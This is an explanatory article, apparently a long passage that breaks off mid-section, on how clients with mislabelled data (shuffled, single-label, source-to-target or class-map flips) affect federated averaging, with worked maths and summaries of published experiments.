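# How clients with shuffled or flipped labels degrade federated averaging

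## Federated averaging and the ways client labels go wrong

Federated averaging trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave the devices or institutions holding them. A central server sends out the model, each participant trains it on its own examples, and the server averages the returned versions. According to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), Google has used federated learning for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk. The paper also reported that working applications at the time combined models only by plain averaging.

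The models learn from examples that pair an input, such as an image of a handwritten digit, with a label, the answer the model should give. Because the examples stay with their owners, nobody checks the labels. Some will be wrong, and the errors may cluster, so that one participant has mostly bad labels while the others have good ones. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how much such a minority degrades the shared model.

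### One round of FedAvg

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017) introduced federated averaging in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and called it FedAvg. They had mobile phones in mind as the participants, or clients, but hospitals and banks can also be clients. The server holds the global model, in effect a long list of numbers (its parameters), and improves it in rounds of four steps each.

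1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current global model, $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client splits its examples into small batches. For each batch $b$ it works out the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the model's error grows fastest) and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ sets the length of the step. One pass through all the batches is an epoch, and the client runs several.
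3. The client sends its new parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$, back to the server. Its inputs and labels stay where they are.
4. The server takes the mean of the returned models, weighted by how many examples each client holds:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients in the round, $n_k$ is the number of examples on client $k$, and $n$ is the total number of examples on those clients. (As printed, the original algorithm sums over all clients, but the weights have to add up to one over the clients that take part.) A client with 600 of the round's 3,000 examples gets a weight of 0.2. Whether the client's labels are right does not affect its weight.

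Running several epochs between averages reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues reported that FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronized stochastic gradient descent.

Experiments implement these steps quite differently. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources*, divided CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients. They ran 2,000 rounds, each with 20 sampled clients and five local epochs. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, used 50 clients and ran 200 rounds, each with five sampled clients and one local epoch. They also took an unweighted mean, which equals FedAvg's weighted mean when all clients hold equal amounts of data. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than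 Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied a similar algorithm in which every client sends a running average of its gradients after each step, so no client trains alone for several epochs. Their results may therefore not fully carry over to FedAvg.

### Why the server cannot see a wrong label

In conventional training, whoever assembles the dataset can inspect it, but a federated server receives only parameters and cannot check an image against its label. Tolpegin and colleagues trace the weakness of federated training to this lack of inspection. Li and colleagues also conclude that without access to the data, the server cannot directly measure the data's quality.

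Indirect signs don't reliably show which clients have bad labels. The server's operators can use a clean test set to see that the global model has become worse, but not whose labels are to blame. Unusual parameters don't identify the client either, because honest clients' data also differ (researchers call this heterogeneity), and someone with odd handwriting will also produce an odd model. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) says that heterogeneity and privacy constraints together make abnormal clients hard to spot during averaging. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes even detecting the presence of bad data as a challenge, and finding the client responsible is harder. McMahan and colleagues left clients that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their original paper.

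Many wrong labels are accidents. McMahan and colleagues expected devices to infer labels from what their users do, but if a phone treats deletion as a sign that a photograph is bad, accidentally deleting a good one produces a wrong label. Li and colleagues mention systematic mislabelling, as well as crowd workers who are biased or make mistakes. A hospital that applies a diagnostic code differently from every other hospital would be mislabelling systematically.

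Other wrong labels are deliberate. Li and colleagues point to attackers who inject false readings into sensor networks. Peng and colleagues imagine hackers inside a large organisation who mark spam as "non-spam" to spoil the shared filter. Tolpegin and colleagues describe how an adversary might enrol its own devices, take over other people's or bribe their owners. Relabelling data requires no knowledge of the model. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (2023) defines data poisoning to include clients that use bad data "actively or passively", and the motive makes little difference to anyone trying to detect the problem. A corrupted client is therefore one that trains as instructed but has wrong labels, whether by accident or intent.

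### Four kinds of corruption

Experimenters imitate these faults by dividing a clean dataset among simulated clients and changing some clients' labels. They do this in four main ways.

Label shuffling randomly permutes the labels within a client. The client keeps its count of each label, but the labels no longer carry information about the inputs. Single-label flipping gives every example on a client the same label, drawn at random for that client, so two corrupted clients will probably have different labels. Source-to-target flipping relabels all examples of one chosen class as another chosen class and leaves the rest unchanged. Class-map flipping relabels every class by a fixed rule, such as changing label $b$ to $9 - b$, so all corrupted clients have the same labeling errors.

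Suppose a client has ten images of handwritten digits, one of each digit in order. The table's last column gives the percentage of labels that would be wrong across the whole system if one client in ten had the given fault and all clients were the same size.

| Corruption | The client's ten labels | Wrong on this client | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 | 0 of 10 | 0% |
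| Label shuffling | 3 1 7 0 9 2 8 5 6 4 | 9 of 10 | 9% |
| Single-label flipping (4 drawn) | 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 | 9 of 10 | 9% |
| Source-to-target flipping (7 becomes 1) | 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 1 8 9 | 1 of 10 | 1% |
| Class-map flipping ($b$ becomes $9 - b$) | 9 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 0 | 10 of 10 | 10% |

In the shuffled row, the image of a 1 has kept its correct label by chance. With ten balanced classes, this happens to one label in ten on average.

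Papers rarely use these names, and "label flipping" can refer to several different operations. Li and colleagues use it for single-label flipping. Tolpegin and colleagues use it for source-to-target flipping, with dogs relabelled as cats in one of their tests, and the review by Nguyen and colleagues gives a similar example, with 1s relabelled as 7s. Peng and colleagues use it for class-map flipping in their experiments, which also include a "dynamic" variant that gives each example the label with the lowest probability under the current global model. *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* (Bhatnagar, Chattanathan and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for flipping a set percentage of each corrupted client's labels, from 10% to 100%, with no particular class as the target.

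The differences are large enough to spoil a comparison. Li et al. and Tolpegin et al. both tested CIFAR-10 with 30% of clients "flipped", but about 27% of all labels were wrong in the Li experiment and about 3% in the Tolpegin experiment.

### Corrupted clients and wrong labels

The corrupted share, δ, is the fraction of clients with corrupted labels. The fraction of all labels that are wrong is usually smaller. If all clients hold the same number of examples, it equals $\delta q$, where $q$ is the fraction of wrong labels on a corrupted client. Suppose δ is 10% and there are ten balanced classes. Source-to-target flipping mislabels one class on each corrupted client, so $q$ is 10% and 1% of all labels are wrong. Shuffling has a $q$ of about 90%, so about 9% of all labels are wrong.

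For shuffling, $q$ also depends on the mix of classes that the client holds. A shuffled example keeps its correct label with a probability equal to its class's share of the client's data. Averaged over the client, this gives

$$q = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

where $p_c$ is the share of class $c$. Ten equal classes give 0.9. A client with eight 3s and two 5s gives only 0.32, and if a client holds nothing but 3s, shuffling changes nothing at all. Single-label flipping behaves differently. When the new label comes from all ten classes with equal chance, 90% of the client's labels will be wrong on average, however lopsided its data. The two corruptions look equally severe in the table above because the toy client has one of everything.

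Bhatnagar and colleagues varied δ and $q$ separately. If 40% of clients flip 20% of their labels, 8% of all labels are wrong, and the same is true if 20% of clients flip 40%. But logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, did worse when few clients flipped many labels, while a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron) did worse when many clients flipped few. Researchers therefore need to report both numbers.

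FedAvg itself creates two further complications. It weights clients by their number of examples, so if the corrupted tenth of clients holds 30% of the data, it gets 30% of the weight. The corrupted share also varies with the clients drawn in each round, and 10% is only its long-run average. In the default set-up of Tolpegin and colleagues, five of the 50 clients are corrupted and five take part in each round. Counting the possible draws gives about 58% of rounds with no corrupted client, about 35% with exactly one, which then makes up a fifth of the average, and about 7% with two or more.

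### Wrong labels and false updates

A corrupted client runs the same training code as an honest one, and only its labels differ. Peng and colleagues formally define poisoned clients as those that hold wrong labels but follow the protocol exactly. Researchers call it data poisoning when someone mislabels the data on purpose. In model poisoning, the attacker instead changes the parameters directly, so the server may receive values that no training run would have produced.

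Data poisoning is more restricted than model poisoning. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats it as a special case of model poisoning, because bad data change what the client sends, and an attacker who can send any parameters could send the ones that bad labels would have produced. An attacker who can only change labels cannot send arbitrary parameters. A forged update can be any size, but Peng and colleagues prove that for softmax regression, a standard linear classifier, the gradient from a single example is at most twice the size of its input, whatever its label.

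Experiments also show that poisoned labels do less damage to a plain average than tampered parameters do. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested both on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer. Poisoned labels on 0.1% of clients lowered the accuracy of a plain average from 83.4% to 81.4%, while tampered parameters from a tenth as many clients (0.01%) lowered it to 73.4%. Demonstrations that a handful of hostile clients can ruin a plain average usually involve tampered parameters, so they are poor evidence about clients whose only fault is their labels.

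### Measuring the harm

The most common measure is overall accuracy, the percentage of all test examples that the final global model classifies correctly. The test examples have correct labels and come from outside the clients' training data. Harm is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same training with no corrupted clients.

Overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. If the test set has ten equal classes and the model misclassifies every example of one class but does as well as before on the others, overall accuracy falls by at most ten percentage points. For source-to-target flipping, researchers therefore also report source-class recall, the percentage of test examples truly belonging to the relabelled class that the model classifies correctly. When Tolpegin and colleagues corrupted 40% of clients in their CIFAR-10 experiment, overall accuracy fell only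 from 78.3% to 74.4%, but source-class recall fell to zero.

Worst-client accuracy is the global model's lowest accuracy on any one client's own test data. It matters when clients' data differ, because a large drop for one client may barely change the average over all test examples. Suppose recall for the digit 7 drops by 45 points and nothing else changes. Overall accuracy on a balanced test set then drops by 4.5 points, but accuracy for a client whose data are 80% 7s drops by 36 points.

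The literature is split on whether a small minority of mislabelled clients endangers a plain average or is merely diluted by it. Tolpegin and colleagues (2020) concluded that even a small proportion of corrupted clients can do significant damage, while Shejwalkar and colleagues (2021) found that the plain average holds up well at the proportions they considered realistic. In their 2026 review, Nguyen and colleagues call label flipping simple yet effective, but also report the counterargument that averaging may dilute the poisoned signal.

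## How mislabelled clients move the averaged model

A plain average mixes the corrupted clients' updates with the honest ones in every round. This limits the corrupted clients' influence to their share of the weight, but never removes it. A simple model of training shows how far a given share can move the result.

### The pull on the average

Suppose that all clients hold the same number of examples and that a fraction δ of them are corrupted. A client's update is the difference between the model it returns and the model it received. If $\Delta_h$ is the mean update of the honest clients and $\Delta_c$ that of the corrupted ones, FedAvg changes the global model by

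$$\Delta = (1-\delta)\,\Delta_h + \delta\,\Delta_c$$

At δ = 0.1, the corrupted update has a tenth of the weight in the average. It disturbs the model only slightly in any one round, but the disturbance recurs, so its effect should be judged by where the model converges.

Quadratic losses give an exact answer. Picture the honest clients' loss as a bowl whose lowest point is $w_{\text{honest}}$, and the corrupted clients' loss as a bowl of the same shape whose lowest point is $w_{\text{corrupted}}$. If both have curvature $c$ (a measure of how steeply the sides rise), their gradients at a point $w$ are $c(w - w_{\text{honest}})$ and $c(w - w_{\text{corrupted}})$. The global model stops moving when the weighted gradients cancel:

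$$(1-\delta)\,c\,(w - w_{\text{honest}}) + \delta\,c\,(w - w_{\text{corrupted}}) = 0$$

$$w = (1-\delta)\,w_{\text{honest}} + \delta\,w_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The model therefore ends up a fraction δ of the way from the honest optimum to the corrupted one. Its excess loss on honest data is $\frac{c}{2}\,\delta^2\,\lVert w_{\text{corrupted}} - w_{\text{honest}}\rVert^2$.

In a one-parameter example, the best value of $w$ is 4 for the honest clients and −6 for the corrupted ones, and the honest loss is $(w-4)^2$. With a corrupted share of δ = 0.1, the model settles at 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−6) = 3, and the excess loss is 1. If the corrupted clients had trained alone, the model would have settled at −6, with an excess loss of 100. Doubling δ to 0.2 moves the model to 2 and raises the excess loss to 4. The excess loss in this example grows with δ², so small corrupted shares add very little loss. Peng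 and colleagues prove an error bound for the plain average that also grows with δ².

The corrupted clients' pull does not build up from round to round. At $w = 3$ the model is 1 unit from the honest clients' optimum and 9 units from the corrupted clients' optimum, but the honest clients have nine times the weight, so the two pulls are equal. If the model moved any closer to the corrupted clients' optimum, the honest pull would be stronger.

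The equal-curvature assumption holds in linear regression with squared error when clients' inputs are distributed alike, because the curvature depends only on the inputs and wrong labels don't change it. With equal curvature, taking several local steps per round doesn't change where the averaged model settles, because each client covers the same fraction of the distance to its own optimum. When curvatures differ, clients with higher curvature have more influence on the averaged model. If the corrupted clients' curvature were four times as large, the example with δ = 0.1 and one local step per round would settle at about 0.92 instead of 3.

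*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* notes that if every client takes one gradient step on all its data, averaging the resulting models is the same as taking one step on the pooled data. In that case, mislabelled examples do the same harm whether they are concentrated on a few clients or scattered through one central dataset. Concentrating them on a few clients can only change the harm if only some clients take part in each round or if clients train for longer between averages.

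In a classifier, this displacement shifts the boundary between classes. Li and colleagues illustrate this with three clients jointly training a logistic regression on two classes that a straight line can separate. With clean labels, FedAvg finds a line close to the true boundary. When one client gives all its examples the same label, the line moves away from that boundary. Because one client in three is a large corrupted share, the example shows the direction of the effect better than its likely size.

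### Why wrong labels pull harder as the model improves

Most classifiers train on a loss called cross-entropy, for which the pull of an example depends on how well the model already does. The network gives each class $i$ a score $o_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the labelled class, or $-o_{\text{label}} + \log \sum_j e^{o_j}$. Differentiating the first term with respect to $o_i$ gives −1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Differentiating the second gives $p_i$. The gradient at the output is therefore

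$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Training moves the scores in the opposite direction, so it raises the labelled class and lowers the rest.

Suppose there are ten classes, and the model gives an image's true class a probability of 0.95 and each of the other nine about 0.0056. If the label is correct, the gradient is −0.05 for the true class and 0.0056 for each of the others, and its length is about 0.053. If the label is wrong, the gradient is 0.95 for the true class and −0.994 for the labelled class, and its length is about 1.375, roughly 26 times the length for the correct label.

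The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities, again with the remainder spread evenly.

| Probability of the true class | Gradient length, correct label | Gradient length, wrong label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (untrained) | 0.949 | 0.949 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.527 | 1.080 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0.211 | 1.265 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 0.053 | 1.375 | 26 |
| 0.99 | 0.011 | 1.406 | 133 |

In an untrained model, correct and wrong labels produce equally long gradients. As the model learns, the gradients from correct labels shrink, while those from wrong labels stay long. If 10% of labels are wrong and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, the wrong labels supply about three quarters of the total gradient length (0.1 × 1.375 against 0.9 × 0.053). A small minority of mislabelled clients therefore has more influence on the average update as the other clients converge. Three quarters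 overstates their effect if the wrong labels are spread over many classes, because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel.

Longer gradients do not let the mislabelled minority determine the model's prediction, though. If the model cannot tell a set of images apart and 10% of them have wrong labels, the correct labels push the true class's score up with a strength of $0.9(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that class, and the wrong ones push it down with a strength of $0.1p$. The two balance at $p = 0.9$, where both are 0.09. Above that the downward push is stronger (0.095 against 0.045 at $p = 0.95$), so the probability falls, and below it the upward push is stronger (0.18 against 0.08 at $p = 0.8$), so the probability rises. Honest clients alone would have driven the probability towards 1, so the wrong labels make the model less confident, but it still gives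 the right answer.

### Where the conflict appears in the network

Source-to-target flipping confines this conflict to two classes. If the corrupted clients label cats as dogs, they still agree with the honest clients about the other eight classes, and the errors on those classes shrink as the model learns. The errors on the cat and dog outputs remain, because honest clients raise the cat score on pictures of cats while corrupted clients lower it. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) derive this from the gradient formula above in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* and check it on real networks.

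In one test, a single client trained twice on its CIFAR-10 images, starting each time from the same global model, a network with about 11 million parameters. The client used correct labels the first time and labelled its cats as dogs the second time. The test compared the sizes of the two updates and the angle between them.

| Part of the update | Size with correct labels | Size with cats labelled as dogs | Angle between them |
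|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69° |
| Cat and dog outputs | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Other outputs | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

Across all parameters, the two updates are almost identical. For the parameters that feed the cat and dog outputs, the corrupted update is 2.8 times as large as the honest one, and the angle between them is more than 90°, so they partly oppose each other. The ratio is well below 26 because it compares whole clients, and nine tenths of the corrupted client's labels were still correct.

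This is a single comparison on one client, so the exact figures carry little weight. But Jebreel and colleagues saw the same pattern over full training runs with corrupted shares of 10% and 30%. The gradients for the source and target outputs stayed larger than those for the other outputs on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. This pattern helps explain how source-class recall can collapse while overall accuracy barely changes. Most of the network trains normally, and the opposing updates conflict in the few parameters that separate the two classes.

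### What the average would fit with unlimited data

The balance at 0.9 is one case of a more general rule. Li and colleagues describe FedAvg as fitting a mixture of the clients' data distributions, weighted by the number of examples on each client. Suppose the data are iid apart from the labels, so that a given input $x$ is equally likely to turn up on any client. Let $p(y|x)$ be the probability that an honest client gives $x$ the label $y$, and $\tilde{p}(y|x)$ the same probability for a corrupted client. With clients of equal size, the labels that the global model learns from follow

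$$q(y|x) = (1-\delta)\,p(y|x) + \delta\,\tilde{p}(y|x)$$

Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the label frequencies. A global model with unlimited examples and enough flexibility to fit them exactly would therefore output $q$.

Every honest client labels a clearly written 7 correctly, so at δ = 0.1 the honest labels alone give 7 a probability of 0.9. In the worst case, the corrupted clients would all agree on one wrong label, which would get 0.1. For any δ below one half, 7 remains the most probable label, however the corruption spreads δ over the wrong labels. Accuracy counts only the top label, so it would not fall.

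Corrupted clients can more easily change the top label of an ambiguous image. Suppose honest clients would label a scrawled digit a 1 in 52% of cases and a 7 in 48%. If the corrupted tenth always labels it a 7, the mixture gives 0.468 to the 1 and 0.532 to the 7, and the top label changes. This can happen only if the gap between the honest probabilities of the two labels is smaller than $\delta/(1-\delta)$, which is about 11 percentage points at δ = 0.1.

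Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove a general version of this for ordinary, centralised training. If each input has one certain true label, wrong labels leave the best possible classifier unchanged exactly when the true label remains the most common one for every input. If inputs may be ambiguous in any way at all, the guarantee holds only if the errors are spread evenly over all the wrong classes. Under the right conditions, a classifier with ten classes could in principle learn the right answers from data in which almost 90% of the labels are wrong. In a simulation, Zhu and colleagues scattered wrong labels evenly over the MNIST digits, and a small network stayed close to its best accuracy until the error rate neared 90%, when its accuracy collapsed.

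### Networks that memorise wrong labels

Federated networks often do much worse than this. Ke, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Quantifying the Impact of Label Noise on Federated Learning*, also trained on MNIST with evenly scattered errors. They divided the data between two clients and set each client's error rate separately, from 0% to 90%. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the number of wrong labels rose, rather than holding steady up to a threshold, and a linear fit accounted for 98% of the variation.

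Ke and colleagues connect this line to a theorem, but the theorem gives it only limited support, and the experiment is stronger evidence. The theorem shows that the gap between a model's loss on the true labels and its loss on the clients' labels is at most proportional to the amount of label error across the system. For a corrupted minority, that amount is proportional to $\delta q$, where $q$ is now the fraction of wrong labels on a corrupted client. An upper limit on the gap between two losses does not imply that accuracy falls linearly, and Ke and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose.

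FedAvg also fell short of the ideal in *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients. Ten clients took part in each round and trained for five local epochs. The share of wrong labels rose evenly from zero on the first client to a maximum on the last. FedAvg's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 73.4% when the maximum was 40% and 54.2% when it was 80%. The errors were spread evenly over all classes, and even the worst client was below the 90% limit, so a model that fitted the mixture exactly would have kept its accuracy on clear images. However, the clients held different mixes of classes, which the ideal case rules out. Nearly all of them also had some wrong labels, so the result does not measure the harm from a small minority of mislabelled clients.

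The leading explanation for such losses is memorisation. A large network has enough parameters to learn the label of each training image separately, whether or not the label fits the general pattern. The mixture formula assumes that the model treats similar images alike, so that correct labels outweigh wrong ones, and this no longer holds once a network memorises. In centralised training, according to *SELC* (2022), networks at first predict the true class for most mislabelled images and only later reproduce the wrong labels. *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (2020) reports that common remedies against overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, only slow memorisation. Zhu and colleagues found that a large network trained end to end on noisy CIFAR-10 labels got steadily worse as the error rate rose, while a simple linear classifier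 trained on image features already extracted by another network barely got worse.

The evidence for memorisation in federated training is mixed. In 2022 Ke and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with four clients that all had the same label error rate, up to 8%. Test accuracy began to fall after about 20 rounds under each of three federated algorithms, including FedAvg. Overfitting was worse when more labels were wrong, and the training loss also fell more slowly. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in accuracy when clients were iid and had equal error rates, but not consistently when error rates differed between clients. A corrupted minority is an extreme case of unequal error rates, so the case that matters most here has the least direct evidence of memorisation.

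Jiang and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on the network's internal representations. These are the lists of numbers it converts images into before scoring the classes. They found that the representations spread less widely over the available dimensions as error rates rose. A network that uses fewer dimensions has less room to keep classes apart. Adding a penalty that discourages this loss of spread improved nearly all the training methods they tested. This fits their explanation, although such a penalty could also help for other reasons.

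Training for many epochs between averages probably makes memorisation worse, but this is an inference from how FedAvg works. During local training, a corrupted client learns only from its own labels, so honest clients' examples can't counteract the wrong ones. As a rough guide to the time scale, McMahan and colleagues found that models trained on 600 correctly labelled MNIST digits began to overfit after roughly 20 passes through the data. Most experiments use far fewer local epochs than that. A client in a later round also starts again from a global model that honest clients have partly corrected, which weakens whatever it memorised earlier.

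*FedEFC* (2025) claims that label errors often do more harm in federated than in centralised training, and attributes this to decentralised training and the averaging of corrupted updates. The accuracy curves from Ke and Jiang cannot confirm or refute this because they cover only federated runs.

### Too few examples and oversized clients

Even without memorisation, correct labels reliably outnumber wrong ones only when there are enough examples. Suppose an unusual way of writing a 7 occurs five times in all the clients' data, each time on a different client. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least three of the five are wrong is 0.9%. With 15 occurrences, the chance of a wrong majority drops to about 0.003%. But if all five images come from one writer and sit on one client, their labels are right or wrong together, and the chance of a wrong majority is the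 full 10%.

Zhu and colleagues put a price on this. In their bounds, the part of the error that comes from having a limited number of examples $n$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{n}}$$

where κ measures how much of the true label's lead over its rivals survives the corruption. For a clear image on which all corrupted clients agree on the same wrong label, the lead falls from 1 to $(1-\delta) - \delta$, so κ is $1 - 2\delta$. At δ = 0.1, κ is 0.8, and the training set would have to be 1/0.8² ≈ 1.6 times as large to make up for the corruption. At δ = 0.3, κ is 0.4 and the factor is 6.25. These figures apply a worst-case bound to the federated mixture, so they indicate how the cost grows and are not forecasts for any particular system. They do suggest that a corrupted tenth matters little when data are plentiful and more when they are scarce.

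The weighting by dataset size can also undo the majority. If each corrupted client holds $r$ times as many examples as an honest one, the weight that takes the place of δ in the mixture formula is

$$\frac{\delta r}{\delta r + (1-\delta)}$$

If 10% of clients are corrupted and each holds $r$ times as many examples as a clean client, they get a quarter of the weight at $r = 3$ and half at $r = 9$, where even clear images are no longer protected from misclassification. This follows from the averaging rule. McMahan and colleagues expected clients to hold unequal amounts of data, since some people use their phones much more than others.

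### Models that cannot fit the mixture

The mixture result also requires a model that can fit the data exactly, and simple models can't. A linear classifier places one straight boundary between each pair of classes. Wrong labels on images far from the boundary can tilt it, which changes the predictions for images close to it, even if those images are labelled correctly.

An experiment by Peng and colleagues in 2024 fits this explanation. They distributed the data iid across ten clients and flipped one client's labels using a class map. Under plain averaging, softmax regression, a linear classifier, lost noticeable accuracy on MNIST. A small neural network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 both stayed close to their accuracy with clean labels. They did not test why the models differed, so attributing the difference to the linear model's limited flexibility is an inference.

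The linear classifier of Zhu and colleagues probably tolerated wrong labels so well partly because most of their tests scattered the errors over many classes, so the errors' effects on a boundary largely cancelled. Class-map flipping sends all the errors for one class to the same wrong class, so their effects add up. Good features also help, because they keep the classes far apart and leave few images near a boundary.

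### Averaging parameters instead of predictions

The server averages the clients' parameters. In general this differs from averaging their outputs, but for a linear classifier it also averages the clients' scores, because the scores are linear in the parameters. Suppose that, for a given image, nine honest clients each score the label 7 five points above the label 1, and one corrupted client does the reverse. With equal weights, the averaged model scores 7 higher by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 points. The corrupted client would need a 45-point lead for label 1 to produce a tie.

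Neural networks offer no such guarantee. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) states that averaging their parameters is equivalent to averaging their predictions only under an assumption of linearity. *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* (2018) notes that the two are approximately the same when the models' parameters are close together. McMahan and colleagues warned in 2017 that the average of two networks could in principle be arbitrarily bad. When they averaged two digit-recognition networks trained from different random starting points, the result was a poor model. When both networks started from the same point and trained on different data, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone.

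FedAvg starts every client from the same global model in each round, which helps keep their parameters close. Corrupted labels could weaken this effect by sending some clients in a different direction, particularly if they train for many epochs, and the averaged network might then do worse than expected from the corrupted share alone. This too is an inference, and the measurements by Jebreel and colleagues are evidence against it for source-to-target flipping, since mislabelling one class turned the client's whole update by less than half a degree. Shuffling and class-map flipping may move a client further, because they change nearly every label when its classes are balanced.

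## The case that a small mislabelled minority does real damage

Researchers who think a few mislabelled clients are dangerous point out that a plain average includes every client's update, however bad it is. They also argue that the damage can fall on a single class and barely change overall accuracy. They rely on a general proof about averaging and on experiments, mostly from 2018 to 2021.

### Why one client can control a plain average

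Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single client can dictate the result of a plain average if it can send any numbers it likes. Computer scientists call such a client Byzantine, meaning that it may behave in any way at all. In the proof, a server collects one gradient from each of $n$ clients and updates the model with a fixed linear combination of them:

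$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i$$

Here $V_i$ is the vector that client $i$ sends and $\lambda_i$ is its weight, which is never zero. In a plain average of equal clients, every weight is $1/n$. Suppose that client $n$ wants the result to be some vector $U$. It sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\right)$$

and the other clients' contributions cancel, which leaves $F = U$.

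For example, suppose nine of ten clients send a gradient of 2 for a model with one parameter. They contribute 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the average, so to make the average −5, the tenth client has to contribute −6.8, which means sending −68. With 999 honest clients, it would have to send −6,998. Adding honest clients only raises the size of the number that the bad client must send. Changing the weights doesn't help unless the server gives the bad client a weight of zero, which requires identifying it. FedAvg's weighting by dataset size is also a linear combination, so the same argument applies.

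The proof by Blanchard and colleagues does not settle the case of wrong labels, because it assumes that the bad client knows what all the others are sending and can send a vector of any size. A mislabelled client has neither ability and, if it trains as instructed, sends only the vector that training produces. In the example, a client whose labels point it in exactly the opposite direction might send −2, which would reduce the average from 2 to 1.6 but leave its sign correct. For softmax regression, the bound from Peng and colleagues implies that mislabelling a tenth of clients shifts the average gradient by at most 0.2 times the size of the largest input. Training therefore limits a mislabelled client's influence, although plain averaging does not, and only experiments can show how much harm remains within that limit.

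### Relabelled digits on a few machines

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) argued in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a small number of faulty machines can cause a significant loss even if they send only moderate values, which are hard to notice. To show this, they divided the 60,000 MNIST training images randomly and equally among the machines. On the corrupted machines they replaced every label $y$ with $9 - y$, a class-map flip, and let the machines compute their gradients as usual.

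In another test, they replaced the labels on one machine with random digits. This resembles label shuffling, because the labels no longer carry information about the images. Each machine trained its own model, and the server averaged the models only once.

| Model and training | Corruption | Corrupted machines | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, gradients averaged at every step | Class-map flipping | 2 of 40 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 11.2 |
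| Convolutional network, gradients averaged at every step | Class-map flipping | 1 of 10 | 94.3% | 77.3% | 17.0 |
| Logistic regression, models averaged once | Random labels | 1 of 10 | 91.8% | 83.7% | 8.1 |

These losses are large for such small corrupted shares. The logistic regression result with flipped labels fits the earlier explanation that a linear classifier suffers when all the mislabelled examples of one digit have the same wrong label. In the random-label test, the server averaged only once, so the honest machines had no later rounds to correct the result.

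The loss for the convolutional network is harder to explain. With one machine in ten corrupted, nine tenths of the labels for every digit are still correct. A flexible network should therefore learn the correct answer, as Peng and colleagues' neural networks largely did under the same corruption.

Training length may explain part of the difference. The network of Yin and colleagues reached only 94.3% with clean labels, whereas Bhatnagar and colleagues reached 98.9% on the same digits with a convolutional network and ten clients. Training also seems to have stopped early for logistic regression, which with clean labels reached 88.0%, well below the 91.8% that the same kind of model reached when each machine trained separately. Wrong labels may have slowed learning as well as changed where it would have ended. Yin and colleagues also report no repeat runs, and the two class-map tests averaged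 gradients after every step instead of using FedAvg with local epochs.

The same paper contains a theoretical argument for worrying about small shares in large federations. Yin and colleagues considered $m$ machines, each with $n$ examples, that estimate the average of a quantity with $d$ components. They proved that with any method of combining the machines' results, the error will, with some fixed probability, be at least proportional to

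$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\left(\delta + \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\right)$$

The first term depends on the corrupted share, so recruiting more clients cannot remove the harm if the same share of the new clients is corrupted. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as more machines join. For a single number ($d = 1$) and 10,000 machines, the two terms are equal at δ = 1%. But the bound again covers arbitrary behaviour by corrupted machines, and it leaves out constant factors. The sampling term is also much larger for models with many parameters, so a small corrupted share adds relatively little to it.

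### One class relabelled as another

Tolpegin and colleagues (2020) provide the most detailed evidence for this view. They argue that people with no technical skill could ruin a model's performance on a chosen class by relabelling their own data, and that the model would otherwise appear to work normally.

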